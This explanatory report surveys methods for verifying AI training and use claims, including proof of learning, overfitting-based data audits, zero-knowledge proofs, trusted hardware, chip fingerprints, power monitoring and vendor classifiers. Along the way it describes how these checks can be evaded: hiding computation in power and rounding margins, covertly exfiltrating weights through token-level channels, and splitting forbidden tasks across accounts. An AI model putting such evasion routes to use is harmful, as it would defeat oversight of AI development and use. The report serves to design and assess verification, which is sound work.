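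To see whether they fit, the auditor uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to data it has just been trained on. Its loss on those documents falls further than its loss on similar new ones, and the difference then gradually fades. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*.

The held-out documents come from the end of the random order, and the developer does not train on them. Suppose that between two checkpoints the average loss on held-out documents falls from 3.22 to 3.20, while the average loss on the documents listed for that segment falls from 3.22 to 3.15. The average *M* for the listed documents rises from 0 to 0.05, which suggests that the developer trained the model on them during that segment. If *M* for the same documents rises most at some other checkpoint, the record is suspicious.

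The auditor can also estimate how many of the listed documents the developer left out. It calculates the change in *M* over the segment for every document in a sample and finds the level below which the lowest 10 percent of held-out documents fall. If the developer secretly left out a share *κ* of the listed documents, those should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them should fall below that level too. Therefore

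share of listed documents below the level ≥ *κ* × 10 percent.

If only 2 percent of the listed documents are below the level, *κ* can be at most about 20 percent.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They simulated several kinds of false record:

- **Joining two runs.** The record began with checkpoints from one run and continued with checkpoints from another. The weights jumped unusually far at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting effect of the data listed before it.
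- **Inventing checkpoints.** They blended two sets of weights in changing proportions to create a smooth but false path. The loss on held-out documents looked normal, but the invented checkpoints did not show the brief overfitting to the listed data. The auditor needed only 1 percent of the data to see this.
- **Leaving data out.** They omitted 5, 50 or 95 percent of the listed documents in a segment. The estimate from a 1 percent sample consistently told these segments apart from honest ones.
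- **Adding data.** They secretly added 50 percent more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5 percent more text from a collection of computer code. The overfitting test detected neither, because the auditor can't test documents it doesn't know about. However, the weights moved further than expected in the altered segment, and repeating the training confirmed the discrepancy.

The last result matters most for a no-training promise, because a developer that breaks such a promise trains on documents it doesn't list. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions confined to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations. The method is much better at showing that a developer used the data it listed, which would help a buyer who has paid for a model trained on particular safety data.

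The overfitting tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run if the auditor samples 1 percent of the data and repeats no training. In published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to one billion weights, the overfitting was clearer in larger models, although it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. That data doesn't exist in advance, so the developer can't calculate a seed from it beforehand.

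### Why honest repetition gives different numbers

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result from 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

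Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split each large sum into thousands of small calculations and run them at the same time. Different types of GPU split the sums differently, so they add the parts in a different order and round the results slightly differently. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the results of the one before. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results when they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, but two types produced different models even with the same software, data order and seed.

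If an auditor allows for these discrepancies with a generous tolerance, a dishonest developer can hide changes within it. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer and auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. This usually removes the discrepancies, which affect only the last few digits. It can fail when a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If two machines round to whole numbers, and one gets 2.4999 where the other gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when the two would otherwise disagree.

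With this method, three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to copy only about 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step. A dishonest developer could falsify a few of those decisions, but that would give it very little influence over the model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the log for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per step.

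Because honest results now match exactly, the two parties can compare hashes instead of weights. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds its own Merkle tree. If the final strings differ, the parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge can then decide who is right by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. The client can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a false run, but that auditor must pay to repeat the whole run.

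Su and colleagues keep a tolerance but apply it to gradients. Their system, OVIG, is for clients who hire another firm to fine-tune a model. Before the work starts, somebody does a short honest run on different types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ for each weight. They tested ten types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The record gives the size of the difference at many percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and the limit at each one is three times the largest difference recorded there in the honest run. The highest percentiles reveal a large change to a few weights among millions, which a single distance can hide.

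The firm then trains the model, keeps a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and publishes a commitment to all of them. A random draw then selects some of the intervals between checkpoints, and a committee of auditors repeats the training in them. In a modelled run of a million steps, with five auditors each checking 5 percent of the intervals, this added 14.3 percent to the total computation. The figure is for fine-tuning 25 million of the four billion weights in Qwen3-4B, an open model.

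Su and colleagues simulated a dishonest firm that knows the rules and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as it can without failing the audit. With no audit, the attack changed 86 percent of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B. Proof of learning stopped the attack when the auditor compared every step, but all the attacks succeeded when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. Choi and colleagues' overfitting test was designed to check data, so it is unsurprising that it let through the full 86 percent. Under OVIG, no attack succeeded at any spacing. Su and colleagues designed OVIG and used their own simplified versions of the rival methods, so an attack by outsiders would be a stronger test.

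False accusations are a problem here too. The limits generally carried over well from one setting to another, but limits set on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals on another. At that rate, an auditor who checks 25 intervals from an honest firm would wrongly reject at least one about 24 percent of the time, if the errors were independent. The limits therefore have to suit the training job being audited.

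OVIG also relies on money. If the firm cheats in only one interval and the auditors check 5 percent of them, it has a 95 percent chance of escaping, so it must pay a deposit that it loses if it is caught. Let *p* be the probability of catching a cheat, *e* the probability of wrongly rejecting an honest firm, *R* the fee, *L* the deposit, *C* the cost that cheating saves and *V* any other benefit of cheating. Honesty pays better when

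(*p* − *e*)(*R* + *L*) > *C* + (1 − *p*)*V*.

In the modelled run, a deposit of about $493 was enough, but much more would be needed if a developer could gain valuable data by breaking a promise. With *p* = 0.05, *e* = 0.005 and a benefit of $1 million, the fee and deposit together would have to exceed $21 million.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All of these methods require the developer to show somebody its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the weights, then proves that the training calculation leads from the first set of weights to the last. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the calculation, and learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true.

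Such proofs turn the calculation into equations and check the equations at random points. Part of Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, shows how this works for one common operation in a neural network, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It leaves a positive number *z* unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. This isn't addition or multiplication, so the developer also commits to the size of the number, *m*, and to a marker, *s*, which is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations must then hold. The number itself is *z* = *m*(2*s* − 1), the output is *a* = *ms*, and the gradient that passes back through the operation is *g*<sub>*z*</sub> = *g*<sub>*a*</sub>*s*. The auditor picks a random number *r* and checks all three at once:

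[*z* − *m*(2*s* − 1)] + *r*[*a* − *ms*] + *r*<sup>2</sup>[*g*<sub>*z*</sub> − *g*<sub>*a*</sub>*s*] = 0.

If the developer was honest, every bracket is zero and the equation holds for any *r*. If even one bracket is not zero, the equation is at most quadratic in *r*, so at most two values of *r* satisfy it. When the auditor draws *r* from 2<sup>250</sup> numbers after the developer has committed to its values, a false claim has practically no chance of passing. Separate checks must establish that *s* is 0 or 1 and that *m* is not negative. The full proof applies the same idea to millions of numbers at once, and further cryptography hides the numbers from the auditor.

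The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proofs. Sun and colleagues could prove a training step in under a second for a network with ten million weights, all of which they trained, and batches of 64 images. Another system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per step for a different image network of about the same size, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Both networks are far smaller than a commercial language model.

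Researchers have proved training steps for larger models by using only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The largest of these models so far have 13 billion weights. For one of them, proving a single step on a single training example took about 250 seconds on a data-centre GPU, after about nine minutes to commit to the weights. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At 250 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU about 29 days. On a model with three billion weights, the proof took roughly 140 times as long as the training step.

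*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times for the same kind of fine-tuning, about 17 to 31 seconds per step depending on how many weights the developer adds. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into one proof of about four megabytes, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. A customer could therefore check a whole fine-tuning run with very little computation, but the developer would still have to generate a proof for every step.

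Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a finished model's loss instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. They estimate that this would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on the sum of separate measurements of the operations involved. The proof time doesn't depend on the length of the training because the proof doesn't cover the training. The proof could still help an auditor run a membership inference test, since the auditor could trust the reported loss even if the developer refuses to reveal the model's weights.

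Even a perfect proof of training doesn't establish what the hidden dataset contains. The developer would have to prove that as well, and could show, for example, that no document in the dataset has the same hash as any of a customer's files. But a reworded copy of a file has a different hash, so this proof would not detect it. Most proofs of training also work with whole numbers, so they apply to a rounded version of the calculation that GPUs perform in ordinary training.

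### Trusted hardware and signed bills of materials

As an alternative to a mathematical proof, a developer can run the training in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to shield a computation from the machine's owner and to sign statements about it. The hardware hashes the training program when it loads, and the program hashes the data that goes in and the weights that come out. The processor signs these hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the auditor can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key without seeing the data.

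Several systems apply this idea to AI. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlas, which runs training and later use inside Intel's protected environment and enters each step in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. AICert uses a security chip to record which software the machine started with, and it ties the settings, data hashes and final weights together in one signed file. It works only for fine-tuning with a fixed software package.

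Running inside a protected environment slows training somewhat, though far less than producing a zero-knowledge proof would. The greater weakness is that the guarantees depend on a secret key. Srivastava and colleagues point out that they disappear if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Researchers with physical access to such hardware have defeated its protections, and a developer that owns its data centre has that access.

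Vandendriessche and colleagues' own system needs no special hardware. It produces a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. The developer uploads its data, a model and some settings to a training platform that someone else runs. The platform trains the model, hashes the data, the settings and the resulting model, and signs the list. The developer can't run its own programs there because they could falsify the record, so the system accepts only a few standard kinds of training job. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

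Producing the signed list took about 0.4 seconds per job, regardless of how long training lasted. That was 3 percent of the training time for a 13-second job and less than 0.2 percent for a job that lasted nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, and hashing a much larger dataset would take longer.

The list shows whether anyone has altered a file since training. It is less useful to a customer who wants to know what the file contained, because a hash of an archive of a million documents doesn't reveal whether one of them was the customer's. To find out, somebody would have to open the archive, or the platform would have to hash every document separately. The list is also reliable only if the platform's operator is honest and keeps its signing key safe.

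### Cost, secrecy and scale

The choice between these methods depends largely on whom the developer is willing to let see its data:

| Method | Who sees the data besides the developer | Cost | Largest model in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Auditor | Repeating the chosen steps and storing checkpoints | 4 billion weights, a small part of them trained |
| Proof of training data | Auditor | About 1.3% more computation, plus any repeated steps | 1 billion weights |
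| Exact repetition with rounding logs | Auditor | 20–40% more training time, plus a full repetition | 117 million weights |
| Repetition with a gradient tolerance | Committee of auditors | 14.3% more computation | 4 billion weights, a small part of them trained |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | About 250 seconds per single-example step for the largest model | 13 billion weights, with only small additions trained |
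| Trusted execution environment | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | Some loss of speed | Mainly fine-tuning and small models |
| Signed bill of materials | Platform operator | About 0.4 seconds per small job | Small models |

None of these experiments involved a frontier-scale run, one that produces a model among the most capable of its time. Such runs spread each step over thousands of GPUs, and Srivastava and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. The methods that need less computation might still be practical at that scale, since their computation grows roughly in proportion to that of training. But a leading developer would have to give an auditor access to the data and weights it guards most closely. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes and let the auditor examine the originals inside the developer's secure data centre.

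None of these methods would reveal a second run that the developer never recorded.

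## The view that the computing hardware must be accounted for

A developer can copy a dataset or delete a log in minutes, but it can't train a large model without thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip from NVIDIA, draws about 10 megawatts of power, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*. Supporters of hardware accounting therefore start with the chips. If an auditor knows what all of a developer's chips could have done and what the declared work required, then

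hidden computation ≤ total capacity of the chips − computation in the declared work.

If the declared work uses nearly all the hardware's capacity, there is no room for another large training run, but if half the capacity is unexplained, there could have been a second run as large as all the declared work.

Researchers developed most of these methods for governments that want to enforce a law or check each other's compliance with a treaty. Governments can order inspections and track chips from the factory, while a customer has only the rights in its contract.

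### Fingerprints and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the best-known scheme of this kind (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022). It works in five steps:

1. **Fingerprint the weights.** At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It hashes the copy and either stores the hash where only the firmware can write or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts.
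2. **Keep training records.** The developer stores the copied weights, along with a training record for every run.
3. **Inspect a sample of chips.** Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.
4. **Explain each fingerprint.** For every hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them. The two sides check the record on a set of machines that both trust and that has no outside connection, so the data stays secret.
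5. **Track ownership.** Governments follow each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory from which inspectors draw their samples. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips.

The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next fingerprint was due could load harmless weights just before it was taken. The fourth step relies on a stricter version of proof of learning, which also has to work even if the developer forges its own training record.

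The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the training run that inspectors want to catch. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a fingerprint about once every ten days. For a company with 100,000 chips and a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly 770 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within a month. With a limit of 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run, the company would need about 24,000 inspections a year. Both figures are for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from the first half of such a run doesn't prove that the developer went any further.

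Shavit acknowledges several gaps. Nobody had a provably secure way to check the training records. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because inspectors couldn't reliably distinguish neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The scheme doesn't cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models.

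### Guarantee processors

Like trusted execution environments, firmware is vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to the chip, and Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, instead propose a design called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, sign records of it, and block certain work if the chip's owner or a regulator wants.

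*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the guarantee processor could hash the training data as it arrives and count each arithmetic operation once. If every chip in a cluster had one, the developer could use these records to show that the declared runs account for all the operations, leaving none for an undeclared run. This would be direct evidence that the developer had kept a promise not to do something. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

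Both sides would still have to trust the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design so that outsiders could compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks, and nobody knew how much it would slow down the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have them.

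### Recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster

Another approach monitors the data centre's cables without modifying its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some of the hashes, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that the declared models produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

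The developer would not trust a device the auditor built, because it might leak secrets, and the auditor would not trust one the developer built. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with passive optical splitters, glass components that divide the light in a fibre so that each side gets a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. Each side can then check the other's equipment by comparing that copy with its own calculations.

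The device also has to remove places where a developer could hide a message. For example, network packets contain arbitrary numbers, which the device overwrites with random ones. So that neither side controls the random numbers, each side commits to one, both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could encode a message.

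The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. The auditor has to tolerate small rounding differences when repeating a calculation, and a developer can use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to about 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the calculations exactly could nearly close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they point to recent systems that achieve exact repetition under fixed conditions.

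The design doesn't prevent secret training inside the data centre, but it makes the resulting model hard to take out. If the developer used that model to answer customers from the same building, its answers should fail to match those of the declared model. The design protects a customer's files much less. An archive of five million tokens is about 20 megabytes of text, which could leave through the same gap in about four seconds. A record of the files entering the cluster wouldn't prove anything improper either, since the model needs them to answer the customer's questions.

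### Recognising training from outside

An auditor may only want to know whether a set of chips is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Training and inference put different demands on a chip, which affects how much electricity it draws from moment to moment.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to one GPU's power supply and made 1,610 recordings, 680 of them with the work disguised. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including temperature, memory use and power, and took them once a second. Their method needs no extra equipment, but the readings come from hardware that the operator controls.

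Both studies used a classifier trained on examples of AI training and other work. Its accuracy was about 97 percent in the first study and 98 percent in the second, as Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. It did worse when the operator disguised training in some unfamiliar ways. When the operator trained only a few added weights and mixed this work with inference, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent in the first study and as low as 43 percent in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98 percent with another test, which looks for each update to the weights.

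Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. The auditor records the chip while it does only permitted work and later looks for anything that differs from the recording. On one GPU, this method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson used a small model with 168 million weights and didn't test the method against an operator who adapts the hidden training to evade the detector.

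The method fails if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is making the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then detected none of one kind of hidden training, and permitted work raised no extra alarms that might have warned the auditor. Running some known training as a test didn't expose the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of it.

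A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre, but a meter on the building's power supply may be enough to detect a large training run. The chips in such a run all calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in simulation and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. An auditor who tested every five-minute period would expect about three false alarms a day, so a practical system would have to combine results over a longer time.

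The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the auditor would still catch at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, the developer also needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same loss. These results still need testing with measurements from a real data centre.

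Classification can show that training took place, but it can't identify the data used. Most developers' contracts allow them to train models as much as they like, as long as they leave out certain files.

### What the totals can check

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor could estimate a customer's computation from a cloud company's bills and records of which chips it allocated to whom:

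computation = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and uses 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. The total is

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Accounting for the hardware can settle some disputes about the size of a training run. If a contract limits training to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the auditor may not need to know how busy the chips were, because even at full speed they would reach only 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. The contract would have to specify the type of arithmetic, though, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and at double the speed they could exceed the limit.

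Now suppose the same developer secretly fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of a customer's documents. A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, so the run needs

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> = 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

The secret run would use about one part in 74,000 of the total computation, or less than two minutes of the whole cluster's work. If the auditor's estimate of 40 percent use were wrong by one percentage point, the error would be about 1,850 times as large as the secret run. A run on an archive of five million tokens would take the cluster about half a second. If the developer instead mixed the documents into a declared training run in place of other text, the total wouldn't change.

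A power meter doesn't solve this problem, because the energy that an operation uses depends on the type of arithmetic and even on the numbers involved. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a developer could hide from a perfect meter:

hidden operations ≤ [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × declared operations + Δ*E*] / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>.

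Here *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least a hidden one might use, and Δ*E* is the uncertainty about the energy used by everything else, such as idling. The developer does the declared work with as little energy as possible, lets the auditor assume that it took a lot, and uses the difference for hidden work.

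On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51. Each declared operation could therefore conceal about two hidden ones, even without the uncertainty about idling. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes 42 percent of the time and hidden work runs at double speed for the other 58 percent, so the developer could hide 1.16 times as much work as the chip could do in the declared format at full speed. This is an upper limit that a real developer might not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 0.41 times that amount.

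With more information, including the ability to repeat the declared work, the auditor could reduce the limit to 0.059. If that limit applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, the developer could still hide 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough for about 11,000 of the secret fine-tuning runs.

Shavit's fingerprints don't depend on totals, so they could in principle catch a much smaller run. The fine-tuning run would use about 12 chip-days at 40 percent of full speed. With one fingerprint per chip every ten days, it would leave an average of 1.2 fingerprints across all 10,000 chips, with a 30 percent chance of leaving none. Inspectors who examined one chip in a hundred would almost certainly miss it. More frequent fingerprints would improve the odds but interrupt the chips more often.

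### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. These are the ratings for the ones most relevant to contracts:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Available now | They leave out the developer's own machines and other cloud companies |
| Physical inspection | Available now | Inspectors can't watch continuously |
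| Workload classification | Available now with a cooperative operator; otherwise needs engineering | Operators can disguise training |
| Power monitoring | Available now for detecting large loads; needs engineering to identify AI training | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Chip fingerprints with training records | Needs research | Nobody has a provably secure and efficient way to check the records |
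| Operation counters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype of a tamper-resistant counter |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Early versions may be less secure than the design intends |

When Ansari made this assessment, nobody had systematically tested workload classification against operators who try to hide training. The experiments by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson have since begun to do so.

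How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects commercial companies mainly to alter firmware, reorganise their work to fool classifiers or exploit software flaws. Existing techniques, such as chips that run only signed firmware, can in principle stop much of this. Well-funded criminal groups might extract secret keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt its checks with sudden changes in voltage. A government with a semiconductor laboratory could open up and alter individual chips, but hardly thousands of them. The greater danger from such an opponent is a hidden flaw added during manufacturing. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to resist every attack, as long as cheating costs companies and criminals more than compliance and a government's tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

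Simple deception can also fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but they describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines work.

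Even the best mechanisms are useless on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as the computation needed for a violation falls. If nobody has tried to conceal a site with about 10,000 H100s, satellites can usually find it by its large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

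### What a private contract could borrow

Ansari considers cloud companies' records and trusted execution environments among the best options for voluntary industry arrangements. Changes to chips, and schemes that require many companies to cooperate, would effectively require a law. A contract could require a developer that rents its chips to let an auditor see the cloud company's bills. The bills come from a separate business, so the developer can't simply edit them. But the developer could rent from several cloud companies, and the auditor would need to know about all of them.

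A promise to limit computation is the easiest kind to adapt. The parties could agree on a maximum number of FLOP, a period, a type of arithmetic and a list of chips, and give the auditor the right to inspect the machines. The compute thresholds in Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI would have been much easier to check in this form.

A contract that promises not to train on a customer's documents could require the developer to process them only on separate machines used solely for inference. The auditor could then monitor those machines for any training at all, which is much easier than finding out which documents went into a training run. This arrangement would suit a large customer that pays for its own machines better than one that shares a service with thousands of others.

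However, a developer could copy the documents to other machines, and it wouldn't need many. A hundred chips like those in the example, running at 40 percent of full speed, could finish the secret fine-tuning run in about three hours.

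## The view that the vendor should keep control where the model runs

Training records and chip counts can't show whether a customer is keeping a promise not to use a model for mass surveillance, because that use happens after training, through ordinary requests. Supporters of vendor control therefore argue that the vendor should never hand over the model. If the model runs only on the vendor's machines, every request passes through them, and the vendor can block a forbidden request before the model answers.

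### How vendors restrict use

Developers build some restrictions into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests, so that its weights make a refusal likely. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. A trained refusal works wherever the model runs, even without monitoring. But the model has little information beyond the conversation, and users can lie to it.

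A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests, answers or both and estimates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the answer or flags it for review. The vendor can replace a classifier without retraining the main model.

Forbidden requests are rare, so most flags are false alarms. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden, and its classifier catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 forbidden requests and about 10,000 permitted ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A vendor might accept blocking 10,000 permitted requests out of ten million, but it could hardly suspend the customers who sent them.

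Vendors therefore keep logs, and their staff or another model review the flagged requests. Reviewing every flag in this example by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 336 hours of work a day, so it makes sense to start with the accounts that have the most flags. A customer who sends 1,000 permitted requests a month should receive about one flag. If the errors were independent, the chance of this customer receiving ten or more in a month would be about one in ten million. But they aren't independent in practice, since a toxicologist may set off a classifier for poisons every working day. So someone has to read the requests, and if they do break the rules, the vendor can warn the customer or suspend the account.

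In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of finished models, and found that the underlying technology for 15 of them, including output filters, account tracing and off-switches, was already in commercial use. How well these methods work depends on the opponent's role (such as an ordinary user or the company running the model) and skill. Of the twelve combinations of role and skill Ansari considered, output filters were adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against five.

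### Topics, purposes and actions

A classifier can flag a request for nerve gas instructions or a request to identify a person in a photograph, because the topic is in the text, but it can't detect the user's purpose. A police officer, a journalist and a protest's organiser could all use the same words to ask a model to list everyone in a set of messages who plans to attend the protest.

The vendor also cannot track how an answer is used once it leaves the system. If a model identifies the vehicles in a video feed, the result might go to a traffic survey or to a program that aims a weapon. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to train competing models is hard to enforce for the same reason. At most, the vendor may notice an unusual volume or pattern of questions. A careful customer can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and send them from different accounts.

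A vendor that wants an enforceable term should therefore prohibit something it can see in the requests. A ban on identifying people from photographs is much easier to screen for than a ban on unlawful surveillance, although it also blocks users who have good reasons to identify someone.

### What the vendor can see from a distance

How much of this a vendor can do depends on where the model runs:

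| Where the model runs | What the vendor can usually see | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own cloud | Requests, answers and the customer's account | Block requests, update classifiers and suspend accounts |
| Cloud that another company runs for the customer | Whatever the operator agrees to pass on, perhaps only bills | Ask the operator to act |
| Customer's own machines | Nothing, unless the customer sends logs | Rely on trained refusals and withhold new versions |
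| Anywhere, from published weights | Nothing | Rely on trained refusals until somebody removes them |

Anthropic could see very little of how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the military version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, which neither side disputed. Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and the Pentagon used it through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program couldn't block anything, so the limits on use were purely contractual.

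When a vendor publishes a model's weights, it doesn't know who has the model. Anyone who holds the weights can train them further, and Ansari finds that such fine-tuning defeats restrictions inside the model, although controls on an outside platform can survive it. The remaining restrictions are the licence terms. Meta, for example, publishes its Llama models under a licence, and in November 2024 its terms banned military use. That month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Reuters learned this from academic papers the researchers had published. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not switch the copy off.

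### Customers who pay for confidentiality

Many customers don't want a vendor to read their requests, and some pay for a promise that it won't store them. According to Ansari, who collected vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content excluded from the logs or choose "Zero Data Retention". Google keeps such logs for 90 days by default and for 60 days under a safety addendum that covers certain advanced models.

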